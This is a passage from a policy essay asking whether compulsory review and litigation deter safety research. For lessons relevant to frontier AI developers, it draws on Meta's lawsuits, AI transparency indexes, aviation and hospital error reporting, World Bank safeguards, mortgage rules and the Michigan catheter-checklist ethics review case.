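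There is some evidence that Meta had already reacted in this way. In September 2021 the former product manager Frances Haugen leaked internal findings about teenage girls and Instagram to the Wall Street Journal. *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* (Hughes and Swift, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then asked his senior managers whether to stop researching mental health harms altogether. He cited Apple as a company that did not seem to study such harms and got less criticism. Infobae's *Zuckerberg (Meta) sopesó dejar de investigar daños sociales en sus plataformas* (2026) reports that several executives defended the research, and that management decided to continue it but centralise and supervise it more closely. Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both trials, has said that the research teams once had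 more freedom.

Other episodes are harder to blame on leaks or courts. In 2018 staff proposed a public audit, with outside experts, of features that might be addictive. *Facebook researchers previously proposed studying whether features were 'addictive,' documents show* (Duffy, 2026) reports that some employees feared one of the suggested experts would ask for changes the product teams wouldn't make. Meta never carried out the audit, though it says it did other research on the subject. In 2020 Meta ran Project Mercury, in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Lawyers suing Meta on behalf of school districts say in a court filing that it then called off further work, while Meta says the method was flawed (*Meta buried evidence of social media harm*, Dawn, 2025). Both decisions came before the leak and years before the verdicts. If the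 plaintiffs are right about Mercury, Meta avoided further research because it disliked the results, with no reviewer or jury involved.

Avoidance can also happen inside a company that keeps collecting data. Testifying in another trial in August, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said it was "news to me" that employees had limited his exposure to data on teenagers' safety (Bell, 2026, *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*).

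The case that litigation deters safety research therefore rests mainly on Meta's reaction to a leak, and Meta did not go as far as stopping the work. The 2026 verdicts are too recent to have shown much effect, but some early signs suggest they may encourage safety work instead. Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Verdicts Spur Online Product Safety Reassessments* (2026) reported that the verdicts were pushing companies to refocus on children's safety. Doing less research doesn't seem to have protected companies much, either. Zuckerberg complained in his 2021 emails that YouTube and Snap did less of this research than Meta, yet YouTube lost in Los Angeles alongside Meta, and Snap settled before the trial.

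Litigation also differs from review in that a reviewer can tell a company beforehand which tests to run and what will happen if it fails one, while a jury decides years later, with a very wide range of possible penalties. Gil (2026), in *Meta Officially Ruled a 'Public Nuisance'*, reports that in August the New Mexico judge added $567 million to the original $375 million. Meta agreed the same month to pay $17 billion to settle states' claims over teenagers' mental health.

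Anything a developer writes down for a reviewer may one day reach a jury. Olson (2026), in *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*, expects records of internal warnings and testing to shape verdicts against AI companies, which probably can't rely on the 1996 law that protects websites from suits over their users' posts. A review that requires more testing and paperwork could unintentionally raise the cost of admitting a fault.

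### What compulsory and voluntary disclosure have produced

Meta has also faced a disclosure rule like those reviewers use. The European Union's Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms assess their risks and publish the results. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Verdicts Highlight the Role of Meta and YouTube's Design* describes a comparison of Meta's and TikTok's public assessments with internal documents that emerged in American lawsuits. The institute, which favours stronger rules for platforms, found a consistent gap between them. In internal data, for example, the share of minors using safety tools such as screen-time limits was often below 2%. Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers wouldn't turn on an optional reminder to take a break.

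This doesn't fit well with the theory that compulsory disclosure stops companies from looking for hazards, because these companies evidently collected detailed figures and left them out of the published assessments. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can, at least sometimes, find out whether a company has information it should have disclosed. If it can't, a compulsory rule becomes voluntary in practice, and the figures stay unpublished.

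The best record for AI developers is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores companies on how much they reveal about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may come from new questions and newly added companies such as xAI and Midjourney, which scored 14 each. But most companies that took part in both years also dropped, OpenAI by 14 points and Meta by 29.

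Companies tend to publish tests of what their models can do and how they might cause harm. But Wan and colleagues found that companies often say little about their methods and give too little information for anyone to repeat the tests, and that only some let outsiders assess a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers can't tell whether a model did well on a safety test because it had already seen the answers. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, disclosure rewards companies for testing because buyers can believe the results. Buyers mostly can't be sure of published AI safety results, which weakens the commercial reason to produce good ones.

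The index measures what companies say, so it can't show whether any of them tested less, or what they found and kept to themselves. It's also unclear whether requiring more disclosure would improve its quality. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" methods of assessing risk without defining them, and that experts haven't agreed on what those methods are. The paper recommends independent evaluation and tiered disclosure, which gives different readers different amounts of detail. For example, a company might give an evaluator the full results of a test on pathogens and the public only a summary, which would also avoid publishing dangerous instructions.

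### Protecting people who report problems

Other industries have tried to make admitting a fault cheaper. Their protections vary in who benefits, and the evidence for them varies even more.

In December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines. In response, the Federal Aviation Administration set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It soon handed the system over to NASA, because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could ground them. NASA removes names from the reports before anyone else sees them. A pilot who reports within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension, provided the mistake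 was not deliberate and the pilot has had no violation in the past five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976, which is strong evidence that people will report problems under these terms. It is weaker evidence that the system reduced accidents, which have fallen for many other reasons, and nobody can calculate how common a mistake is from voluntary reports. The system would be hard to copy for frontier AI because there are fewer than a dozen leading developers, compared with hundreds of thousands of pilots. Even with the name removed, most readers in the industry could guess whose model a report described. Removing names might work better for individual engineers at those companies.

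Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a US hospital can send its analysis of an error to an approved patient safety organisation, and a patient who sues generally can't obtain that analysis. This legal privilege doesn't stop the patient from obtaining the medical records. In 2019 the inspector general of the US health department reported that 59% of general hospitals worked with such an organisation and that nearly all of those found it valuable. Those are the opinions of hospitals that chose to join, and they don't show that patients became safer. The privilege also has limits. Florida's supreme court ruled in 2017 that it didn't cover incident reports that state law already required. An AI developer could likewise lose a similar privilege for material from a compulsory review unless the law dealt with the overlap.

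Starting with Oregon in 1993, many American states passed laws that made companies' environmental self-audits privileged or gave immunity to companies that reported their own violations. The federal Environmental Protection Agency opposed the privilege and instead offered lower fines. Under its policy, a company that finds a violation through its own audit, reports it promptly and corrects it can avoid the punitive part of the penalty. The company must still give up any money it saved by breaking the rules, and the policy excludes repeat violations and violations that cause serious harm.

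Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied the federal programme in 2008 and found that plants were more likely to report their own violations if they had recently faced enforcement, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for what they reported. For rule-makers, this suggests that leniency works better when there is some prospect of being caught. But plants that reported more violations may not have looked harder for them, since they may have only disclosed what they already knew.

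For AI, the best-known proposal protects outside researchers. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue researchers who test their models in good faith, and not to close their accounts for doing it. Researchers risk losing their accounts because looking for ways to make a chatbot misbehave looks much like trying to misuse it. The evidence is mostly researchers' reports of suspensions and of work they avoided, and it doesn't compare companies that make the promise with companies that don't. This kind of safe harbour also gives developers no legal protection of their own. It may lead to more findings about a company's models, which can be used against the company in court.

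### Whether protection hides wrongdoing

Critics object that this kind of protection would mainly help companies with something to hide, and a finding at Meta supports their case. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that in 2023 Meta found that an Instagram feature had recommended adult groomers to nearly 2 million minors in three months, and that 22% of those recommendations led to a request to follow. These figures became public through a lawsuit, and a broad privilege for internal safety research could have kept them from jurors and parents.

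The hospital law and the pilots' scheme deal with part of this objection by protecting what people report but not the underlying facts. A patient's lawyer can use the medical chart, and the aviation agency can act on radar data. Something similar is possible for AI, because the model still exists after the company has studied it. If the company's report on pathogens were privileged, a reviewer could still rerun the tests and reach an independent conclusion. That only works if the reviewer has proper access and the company must keep both the version it tested and the records of how people used it.

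The company's response to the fault also matters. In the example where the repair costs 28, a company that could stay silent found the fault and sold the product anyway. An unconditional privilege would produce the same result and also protect the company legally. If the protection covers only faults that the company reports to the reviewer and repairs by a deadline, as under the federal pollution policy, a company that does both avoids most of the legal cost of looking, and one that hides its findings gets no protection. A Los Angeles juror who thought Meta had known of a danger and failed to warn would have no reason to object to protection on these terms.

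A conditional protection still gives a company no reason to look for a fault that would cost more than 30 to repair. These may be among the most serious faults, since fixing them might mean retraining or withdrawing the model. The reviewer has to either require the company to test for them, which raises the same difficulty faced by the officials who chose a 150-pound cyclist, or run the tests without waiting for the company.

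## What lending shows about projects that review deters

Models help explain why a slow or expensive review would stop worthwhile work, but they can't show how often that happens, and work that nobody proposes leaves no record. Lending is a promising source of evidence because large lenders record thousands of projects in a standard form, and their staff often know which customers decided not to borrow. The World Bank, which lends to the governments of poorer countries for projects such as roads, dams and water systems, has required environmental reviews of its borrowers' projects since 1989.

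### What a borrower has to do

The Bank calls its rules for preventing harm "safeguards", and it had ten of them for most of the years with good evidence. Six covered the environment and cultural sites, including forests, pesticides and dam safety. One protected indigenous peoples, another protected people who would lose land or homes, and the other two dealt with shared rivers and disputed territory.

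A government that wants a loan must study the damage its project could do, consult the people affected, publish the results and write a plan for limiting the damage. Bank staff advise on the work and check it. If the risks are significant, this has to happen before the Bank approves the loan, which makes safeguards a form of prior approval. The amount of work depends on the project's category:

- **Category A** is for projects that could do serious harm, such as a dam that floods villages. They need a full assessment.
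- **Category B** is for moderate risks and needs a partial assessment, which may be nearly as thorough as a full one or little more than a checklist.
- **Category C** is for projects with little or no likely harm, which need no further assessment.
- **Category F** is for loans to a local bank that lends the money on. The local bank then has to check its own customers' projects.

The borrower pays most of the cost of safeguards. The best source on these costs is the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Safeguards and Sustainability Policies in a Changing World* (2010), in which the Bank's internal evaluators studied projects approved between fiscal years 1999 and 2008. In the 53 projects with figures, the borrower typically spent about $5.9 million on safeguards, which was 5% of the loan and 3% of the project's total cost. For category A projects the median was $8.4 million. The Bank's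 recorded spending on safeguards staff was much smaller, with a median under $40,000. Those records are incomplete, but even the highest estimate from the Bank's regional advisers was $250,000 for a category A project. National laws would have required some of the borrowers' spending anyway.

The Bank's staff also face scrutiny from the Inspection Panel, a permanent body that investigates complaints about projects and reports to the Bank's directors. The Bank set up the Panel after an outside commission found in 1992 that the Bank had failed to enforce its own policies at the Sardar Sarovar dam in India. Environmental specialists at the Bank told the evaluators that the Panel was well-intentioned but expensive and bad for morale. The Panel gives staff a reason to be careful with the projects they approve, but no equivalent body hears complaints about useful projects that governments gave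 up on.

### What Bank staff reported

The evaluators surveyed project leaders and the specialists who check projects. Among those surveyed, 38% of project leaders, 55% of environmental specialists and 72% of social specialists had met clients who wanted to avoid all or part of a project because of safeguards. More than half of the project leaders for Latin America and the Caribbean had met such clients, as had over 40% of those for East Asia and for South Asia.

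The figures have become less precise as they were repeated, even within the evaluation itself. In one chapter, 38% of project leaders report that clients "wanted to avoid" a project, and in the next, the same 38% report that clients did avoid one or drop part of it. A later paper gives the Latin American figure as the share of large proposed projects that clients avoided, but the survey counted project leaders, and the share of projects avoided is unknown.

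Two-thirds of the Bank managers interviewed also said that some clients had avoided or were dropping a Bank project because of safeguards. The Bank's sister organisation, the International Finance Corporation, lends to private companies, and 47% of its investment officers had met a client who wanted to avoid the corporation because its standards might be too expensive or slow.

One African government planned to improve water supply and sanitation in poor urban areas, but it dropped that part of the loan because it couldn't agree with the Bank on how to treat people living there illegally. The Bank's resettlement policy was meant to protect squatters from eviction, but here it kept them from getting better water and sanitation. Managers complained that the policy didn't distinguish projects that would displace squatters from projects that would serve them. This is a deterrent effect in the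 strict sense, because the lost work was worthwhile and was intended to benefit the people the rule protected.

Other cases are harder to judge. Eighteen percent of project leaders said their team had changed a project's scope to keep it out of category A. The survey would count a team that moved a road away from a village, as the review intended, together with a team that cut the most useful stretch of road to avoid a long assessment, in which case the review did harm. The villagers spared by the first change would not appear in any statistic.

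Some borrowers came to the Bank because of the safeguards. Fifteen percent of the managers had clients who wanted the Bank's approval because it made other funding easier to raise. China kept borrowing after it had little need for the money, partly for the Bank's expertise in managing the risks of infrastructure. Its transport ministry then applied what it learned to projects the Bank didn't fund.

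### How much a staff survey can establish

The survey went to 1,195 project leaders, and half of them gave usable answers. The margin of error of about three percentage points accounts for chance in who answered, but not for the possibility that people with a grievance were more likely to reply. The true share of project leaders who had met a reluctant client could be anywhere from 19%, if none of the other half had, to 69%, if all of them had.

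It is also unclear whether 38% is the share of projects with a reluctant client or the share of staff who had ever met one. The instructions asked staff to answer about the last project in which they had been heavily involved. If they did, about two projects in five had a reluctant client. But the evaluators describe clients whom staff "had encountered", and some people probably thought back over their whole careers. A leader who has run ten projects, each with a 5% chance of a reluctant client, has about a 40% chance of having met at least one. Reluctant clients could therefore be common or fairly rare.

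The survey doesn't show what became of the projects. Some governments will have complained and gone ahead, and others will have built the same thing with money from elsewhere. *The Political Economy of World Bank Lending* (Gallagher and Kilby, 2018) repeats a story that a staff member of the Inter-American Development Bank told another researcher. When that bank tried to finance a project in Brazil, the Brazilians immediately refused because of the bank's safeguards. A country of Brazil's size often has other ways to pay. Bank staff don't see the projects of governments that never approached a development bank, so in that respect the survey understates avoidance.

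Even so, the answers deserve some weight. An outside firm ran the survey so that staff could answer anonymously. Project leaders have an obvious motive to blame safeguards for trouble with a client, but the specialists, whose jobs depend on safeguards, reported more avoidance than the leaders did. The specialists may see more of the difficult projects, but they seem unlikely to have made up the avoidance they reported.

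### Whether the safeguards were worth the money

The Bank didn't keep figures on what safeguards achieved, so the evaluators estimated costs and benefits for a few hypothetical projects, using expert opinion and published studies.

| Hypothetical project | Safeguards | Cost | Estimated benefit | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African road through rainforest | Environmental | $9 million | $330 million | 37 |
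| African road through rainforest | Social | $3.2 million | $2.6–4.3 million | 0.8–1.3 |
| Asian water and sanitation scheme | Social | $13.3 million | $14.9–47.2 million | 1.1–3.5 |

The ratio of 37 depends heavily on a low discount rate. The evaluators used 5% a year for the road, because forests yield their benefits slowly, and 12% for the water scheme. They wrote that the benefits of the social safeguards did not exceed the costs, although their own ranges for the two projects mostly lie above break-even. They also noted that some social benefits could not be quantified. For a gold mine and a factory with private owners, every type of safeguard they costed had benefits between 1.5 and 8.2 times its cost.

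These estimates assume that borrowers carry out the plans. In a sample of real projects, the evaluators found evidence that the borrower had properly limited the harm in only two-thirds. They also found that the Bank gave far more attention to safeguards before approving a loan than afterwards. A review that concentrates on the application can impose its full burden on the applicant and lose much of the benefit.

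Even if the figure of 37 is right, the government building the road would pay most of the $9 million, while much of the value of an intact rainforest goes to people in other countries. A finance minister could reasonably look for a different lender, even though the safeguards would be worth far more to the world than they cost. A company that pays for safety research and captures little of the benefit is in the same position. So a client's reluctance is not evidence that a rule is bad.

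### How long the safeguards take

Gallagher and Kilby measured the delay by inferring each project's starting date from its number, because the Bank records when it approves a project but not when work on it began. The Bank has issued these numbers in sequence since 1994, so projects with neighbouring numbers probably started at about the same time. If one of them was approved a year after the other, it probably took about a year longer to prepare.

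Among 7,023 investment projects approved between 1994 and 2016, a typical project took an estimated 293 days to prepare without safeguards and 416 days with them, after controlling for loan size, region, project type, loan type and the country's closeness to the United States at the United Nations. *If You Want Clients to Borrow from the World Bank* (Gehan and Kenny 2023) used a simpler method with data up to 2021. It compared each project's approval date with the average for the hundred or so projects with the closest project numbers, and controlled for fewer differences between projects. The table gives the extra days in each study.

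| Category | Gallagher and Kilby, 1994–2016 | Gehan and Kenny, 1994–2021 | Gehan and Kenny, since April 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 194 | 317 | 189 |
| B | 116 | 123 | 43 |
| F | 116 | 95 | no clear difference |

Both studies found that category A projects take much longer, and Gehan and Kenny's figures suggest that the delay has shrunk. Their model explains only about 6% of the variation in timing, so a project's category is a weak predictor of how long it will take.

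Safeguards also slow spending after approval. Gallagher and Kilby found that projects with safeguards took 1.9 months longer to spend half of their loan and 2.6 months longer to spend three-quarters. The result weakened when they controlled for a borrower's political ties to the United States. With a full set of these controls, only the three-quarters delay held up, mainly because of category A projects.

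The main difficulty with these estimates is that safeguards apply to projects that would have been slow anyway. A dam needs geological surveys and years of design, while a teacher-training programme doesn't. Adjusting for sector and loan size removes some of this difference, but two road projects of the same price can still differ greatly in difficulty if one crosses a city and the other a desert. Part of the 123 days must therefore be time spent planning difficult construction.

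The average delay may also understate what borrowers faced, because both studies include only projects that the Bank approved. If the slowest reviews made governments give up, those cases never entered the data. Gehan and Kenny have indirect evidence that people avoided the slow route. Projects in category A are rare, and they conclude that staff and borrowers are reluctant to propose them. They also point out that category B projects fell sharply in 2020 and 2021, when the Bank was rushing out money for the pandemic, and infer that staff avoided safeguards for the sake of speed. That inference is less convincing, because vaccines and medical supplies need less environmental review than power stations do. The Bank had also just begun classifying new projects by risk level instead of by letter, which would reduce the number in category B even if nobody was avoiding review.

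Staff also have some discretion over the category. Gallagher and Kilby found that a project was about eight percentage points less likely to have safeguards if the borrower held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, where the Bank's main shareholders wanted its vote. The effect was confined to category B, which has the vaguest boundary. They roughly estimate that 50 to 60 projects went without safeguards for this reason. This is a precedent for Castro's fear that approval of AI models would become political, although the Bank favoured governments with votes to offer, and did so by leaving their projects out of the review.

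### Whether the reviewed projects turned out better

A four-month delay might be worth it if it made the project better. When a project finishes, the Bank staff who worked on it rate its outcome. About three-quarters of the 3,634 projects rated before 2015 were rated satisfactory. Gallagher and Kilby found that safeguards lowered a project's chance of a satisfactory rating by nearly four percentage points.

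The gap seems to have narrowed since. In their introduction, Gallagher and Kilby write that safeguarded projects in categories B and F have been somewhat more likely to get satisfactory ratings from 2015 on. But their detailed results show only that adding 689 projects rated up to 2017 cuts the gap by almost half, and what remains could be chance. They suggest the gap narrowed because the Bank was under closer scrutiny while it reformed its rules, but a change in how staff rated these projects would produce the same pattern.

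Lower ratings don't show that safeguards failed. The ratings measure whether a project met its development goals, such as the kilometres of road it built or the number of children it enrolled. The 2010 evaluators criticised the Bank for not treating environmental and social performance as a significant part of that outcome. A dam would score badly if it was late and over budget because the government rehoused every displaced family properly, and it might score well if it was on time and on budget but left the families with nothing. Another flaw is that a borrower with a seat on the Security Council when staff rated its project was about seven percentage points more likely to get a good rating.

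Evidence on environmental harm is more encouraging. Gallagher and Kilby cite work by Rebecca Ray in the Andean Amazon, where infrastructure with environmental and social safeguards was associated with less deforestation than infrastructure without them. That work has the same selection problem, since lenders may have applied safeguards to projects that differed in other ways.

Time spent on preparation can also improve a project. In a 2015 study, Kilby found that World Bank projects with longer preparation were much more likely to earn satisfactory ratings, though he didn't examine safeguards separately. Yet safeguards, which lengthen preparation, go with worse ratings. Perhaps the additional time went into documents when it should have gone into design, which would fit the evaluators' complaint that safeguards had become a matter of complying with procedures. Or perhaps the projects with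 safeguards were harder and would have done even worse without them. The published results can't separate these explanations.

For rule-makers, the number of days a review takes is therefore a poor measure of its burden. The Bank's data include only the total time, so they don't separate useful delay, such as a month in which an engineer finds a better site, from wasted time, such as a month in which a finished report sits in somebody's inbox.

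### The rules since 2018

The Bank has since replaced the safeguards with a new Environmental and Social Framework, which its directors approved in 2016 and which applies to investment projects begun on or after 1 October 2018. The framework covers more hazards, including working conditions and discrimination. It is also meant to match effort to risk, pay more attention to projects once they are under way, and let a country use its own rules if they protect people equally well. An earlier experiment with national rules had disappointed borrowers, who expected to save time on later projects, because the Bank wanted a new study of the country's rules each time.

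The directors asked for an evaluation of the framework after five years. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Implementing the World Bank's Environmental and Social Framework* (November 2024) is the plan for that evaluation. By July 2024, 1,546 projects had come under the framework, 593 of them with more than three years' experience. The Bank had been simplifying its procedures since June 2023 because of complaints about efficiency, and was still doing so. The evaluators found that the data on how projects managed their risks weren't in a usable form, so their first task was to build a database.

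The plan covers how well the Bank has applied the framework, whether it has strengthened borrowers' own systems, and whether projects have turned out better. None of its main questions is about governments that stayed away, and the portfolio includes only projects that went ahead. But the plan includes a new staff survey. The 38% figure reflects rules that the Bank no longer applies to new projects, and repeating the 2010 question about reluctant clients, with clearer wording, would show whether the reforms had affected avoidance.

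### Counting the loans that lenders never made

Economists can better detect missing loans when a rule draws a sharp line through a large market, as American mortgage regulation does. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required lenders to make a reasonable, documented effort to check that a borrower could repay. The rule took effect in January 2014. A borrower who can show that the lender skipped the check can sue for damages, which may include up to three years of interest and fees, and can use the failure as a defence against foreclosure.

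Lenders can largely avoid that risk by making a "qualified mortgage", a loan that meets a list of conditions and so gets a safe harbour. When the rule began, one condition was that the borrower's total monthly debt payments could not exceed 43% of monthly income. The regulator exempted loans that the government-backed companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were willing to buy, so the limit mattered mostly for "jumbo" loans, which are too large for those companies.

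This is closer to the threat of having to justify a decision in court years later than to mandatory review in the usual sense, because no official examines the loan beforehand. It is useful evidence because loans at 42% and 44%, on either side of the 43% line, are almost the same apart from their legal treatment.

In *Regulating Household Leverage* (2020), Anthony DeFusco, Stephanie Johnson and John Mondragon compared jumbo loans made before and after the rule. Once it took effect, loans just above the line became scarcer and loans just below it more common. The increase below the line was smaller than the drop above it. The two would have matched if every affected borrower had borrowed a little less, so the shortfall is an estimate of the loans that lenders never made.

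Of every hundred loans that lenders would otherwise have made above the line, the rule eliminated about 15 and made about 17 smaller relative to income, while about 68 went ahead unchanged. Interest rates on the loans above the line rose by only 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points, or $600 to $900 a year on a loan of $600,000. That is too little to explain why so many borrowers would give up, so lenders must have been turning people away instead of charging them for the risk.

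Lending fell most at lenders that relied on outside brokers to find borrowers and prepare the paperwork. These lenders can't easily be sure that a broker checked the borrower's income properly, but they are liable if the broker didn't. So the effect of a rule may depend heavily on how confident people are that they can prove they obeyed it.

The benefit looks modest, since DeFusco and his colleagues estimated that cutting debt in this way would have reduced default rates only slightly during the housing crisis. Their method depends on nothing else having changed for heavily indebted jumbo borrowers at the start of 2014. Some loans may also have crossed the line just because lenders began documenting a bonus or a second job that they would previously have ignored. The estimate applies only to loans near one line in one part of the market. The regulator has since replaced the 43% limit with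 a test based on the loan's price.

The method counts missing loans without asking anybody why they're missing, which the World Bank survey couldn't do. It needs thousands of similar cases on both sides of a published threshold, and there are so few frontier AI developers that it would be hard to find missing safety studies this way.

### Small mortgages

Mortgage lending also shows how fixed costs make small loans less profitable. A lender has to verify income, order a valuation and keep records in much the same way for a $70,000 loan as for a $700,000 one, but it earns far less from the smaller loan. The Mortgage Bankers Association, an industry body, put its members' average cost of making a loan at about $11,000 in 2023. That figure includes sales commissions, which are lower on smaller loans, and compliance is only part of the rest.

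In 2018 the Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation, reported that buyers used a mortgage for about a quarter of the homes that sold for $70,000 or less in 2015, compared with about 80% of those that sold for between $70,000 and $150,000. Regulation can't be the whole reason for the gap, because cheap houses are often in poor repair and many of the buyers are investors with cash.

In *Regressive Mortgage Credit Redistribution in the Post-Crisis Era*, Francesco D'Acunto and Alberto Rossi (2022) found that American lenders moved from small mortgages to large ones after 2011, and argued that post-crisis reforms had raised the fixed cost of making a loan. Other things also changed in those years, so it is uncertain how much of the shift the reforms caused. The regulator seems to have anticipated the problem, since the qualified-mortgage rule lets lenders charge proportionately higher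 fees on small loans.

The invented safety studies of different sizes showed the same pattern. Of the lending results, this one probably transfers most easily, because it depends on arithmetic and not on anything specific to houses.

### What carries over to safety research

The World Bank figures concern lending, not research, and are easy to misuse in a debate about AI. The Bank's safeguards require a study of possible harm, and the reviewer might stop the project itself, such as a dam. The 38% therefore concerns governments that didn't want to bring their dams, roads and water schemes to the Bank, and isn't evidence that anybody did less research into hazards. Borrowers told the evaluators that without the Bank's policies their risk assessments would have been less comprehensive and would have ignored people without legal title to their land.

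The closest AI equivalent is review of a model before release. If lending is a guide, such review should lead companies to do more to study the hazards of the models they submit, but also make them somewhat reluctant to submit models and lead them to redesign some to avoid the strictest category. The lending evidence is less encouraging about the quality of that study, because the Bank's attention often lapsed after approval.

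When a rule makes researchers get permission for an experiment, the study itself is the project awaiting approval, and it can be avoided in the way the Bank's staff described. The avoidance would probably be stronger, because a developer who stands to gain little from a safety study has less reason to persist than a government that wants a road or a family that wants a house. Even some of those borrowers gave up. In the earlier example of a $2 million study, a delay of 123 days would use up nearly all of the expected return, and category A's 194 days would turn it into a loss of about $66,000. Those figures assume that the team does nothing useful during the delay, though, and a good research team would find something useful to do.

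The effect of review also depends on the alternatives. A government that avoids the World Bank may build the same dam with a lender that has weaker safeguards. A developer facing a national law can't switch to a less demanding reviewer as easily, but it can move the work abroad, shrink the experiment until the law no longer applies, or drop it.

Shrinking the experiment most resembles what the Bank's project leaders did to stay out of category A, but the effect is different in research. Routing a road well away from a village usually makes it a better road, whereas using a weaker model to keep an experiment below the review threshold may reveal nothing about the models that prompted the threshold.

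## What ethics review of research on people shows

For about fifty years, medical reviewers have decided whether studies may begin, whereas reviewers in the lending cases examined roads, dams and water schemes. Many of the medical studies are about safety, such as whether a change in hospital routine prevents infections.

### What a review board decides

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee at a hospital or university that must approve a study on people before it starts. American boards work under the Common Rule, a regulation that several federal agencies adopted in 1991. Morris, Jussim and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is the Thing*, explain that a board has at least five members, including one from outside the institution, and that the regulation requires review only of research that uses federal money or staff. Many institutions send their other studies to the board anyway.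 Researchers must also go back to the board whenever they change an approved plan.

To approve a study, the board must find that the researchers have minimised the risks to participants and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits and the importance of what the study might teach. It must also find that participants are chosen fairly and will give informed consent, unless the study qualifies for a waiver of consent. Under the rule, boards should not count the long-range effects of applying the findings as risks. A study that could endanger the wider public needs another kind of review, such as review under the controls on dangerous pathogens.

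Ethics review of research on people is tiered. Some low-risk work, such as most anonymous surveys, is exempt. Other work with minimal risk can get expedited review, in which one experienced board member decides. The full board reviews the rest at a meeting.

Ethics review of research on people came out of scandals. From 1932 to 1972 the US government watched the progress of untreated syphilis in black men at Tuskegee, Alabama, without telling them what disease they had. Honeycutt and Weiss wrote *How institutional review boards threaten groundbreaking research in higher ed* for a free-speech group that thinks the boards now overreach, but they accept that nobody should want to return to those days.

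### The Michigan checklist

Intensive care patients often need a catheter, a thin tube that runs into a large vein, and bacteria on the tube can cause deadly blood infections. In 2003 Peter Pronovost, a doctor at Johns Hopkins University, began working with the Michigan hospital association to reduce these infections, in a project called Keystone. Staff were to wash their hands, clean the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, use sterile barriers, avoid the vein in the groin and remove any catheter the patient no longer needed. The project also included a programme to improve each unit's safety culture.

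Pronovost and his colleagues published the results in *An intervention to decrease catheter-related bloodstream infections in the ICU* (2006). Among the 103 intensive care units that reported data, the mean rate fell from 7.7 infections per thousand days of catheter use to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months. A statistical model estimated a reduction of 38% in the first three months and 66% after 16 to 18 months (95% confidence interval 50% to 77%).

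Someone then complained in writing to the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the US health department agency that enforces the rules on boards. They alleged that no board had reviewed the project beforehand and that nobody had consented to take part. OHRP upheld the complaint on 19 July 2007 (OHRP, 2007).

Hopkins had argued that the hospitals were improving the quality of their care and that this wasn't research. OHRP based its response mostly on the researchers' own documents. Their application to the Hopkins board listed hypotheses about infections and deaths. Someone had ticked the box for research on human subjects on the federal grant form. The published article called the programme a "study intervention" and described a test of whether infections would fall. OHRP concluded that quality improvement can also be research, and that both the patients and the staff were its subjects.

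The Hopkins board had declared the project exempt under a category for studies of existing records. OHRP pointed out that the records didn't exist when the researchers applied, and that the project changed how hospitals treated patients. Pronovost told Relias Media, in *Fallout from controversial OHRP decision regarding IC may confuse PIs, IRBs*, that his team had planned to ask for expedited review until the board told them the project was exempt. If so, the researchers got into trouble for following the board's advice.

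By 6 November Hopkins had told Pronovost to suspend the project until a board approved it, and he had confirmed that data collection had stopped. OHRP noted that the university was also checking its other quality-improvement proposals that sought federal money. The hospital association advised its members to suspend "all activities" related to the project, according to OHRP's letter to the association. When the association asked how to tell whether such work counts as research, OHRP replied that it was still developing guidance.

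### Whether the agency reversed its position

On 30 December 2007 the surgeon Atul Gawande attacked the decision in the New York Times. OHRP replied in January that it had never stopped a hospital from using the checklist. According to Relias Media's *OHRP action shuts down quality improvement research in Michigan*, the agency said that hospitals adopting such measures only to improve care did not need to consider the regulations. The project needed review because its purpose was to find out whether the programme worked.

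OHRP closed the case on 14 February 2008 and told Hopkins that the project had "evolved" (OHRP, 2008). Hospitals now used the checklist because they believed it worked, and they sent Hopkins only data without names, so no research on human subjects remained for a board to review. OHRP added that the original project would probably have qualified for expedited review and a waiver of consent. Its acting director announced the decision the next day and said that the regulations "should not have inhibited this activity", according to OHRP's statement.

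OHRP never withdrew its finding that the original project had broken the rules, though people often say it reversed itself. In its letter to the hospital association, OHRP accepted that the association had made an "unintentional error" in classifying the project. When Pronovost asked in April about taking the programme to other states, the agency approved his plan and described its analysis as consistent with the earlier one. Under OHRP's *Indwelling Catheter QI Procedures* (2008), the programme itself needs review at any hospital that adopts it for a research purpose or alters it to answer a research question. Otherwise, only the data collection might need review.

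The test is clear enough to use, but oddly, it lets a hospital introduce an unproven routine for every patient without a board's permission unless the hospital plans a proper study of whether the routine works. Pronovost told Relias Media that any attempt to collect data would now fall under the regulations. That was an exaggeration, because OHRP said hospitals could track their own results. But it is still hard to tell tracking results from studying them. Whicher (2015) describes hospital staff and ethics committees who are unsure which projects need oversight, and concerns that the uncertainty causes significant burdens.

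A rule on AI experiments could repeat this mistake if it required approval only for changes made as research. A company could then change a model's safeguards for every customer without permission, but would need approval to run a controlled test of the same change.

### What the pause cost

The suspension lasted at least three months, from 6 November or earlier until OHRP closed the case on 14 February. It stopped data collection and staff surveys, and Gawande wrote that Hopkins also halted plans to extend the programme to New Jersey and Rhode Island. Hospitals in Michigan could have kept using the checklist throughout, and by January the association was describing the suspended activities as data collection and surveys, so most patients there probably lost little.

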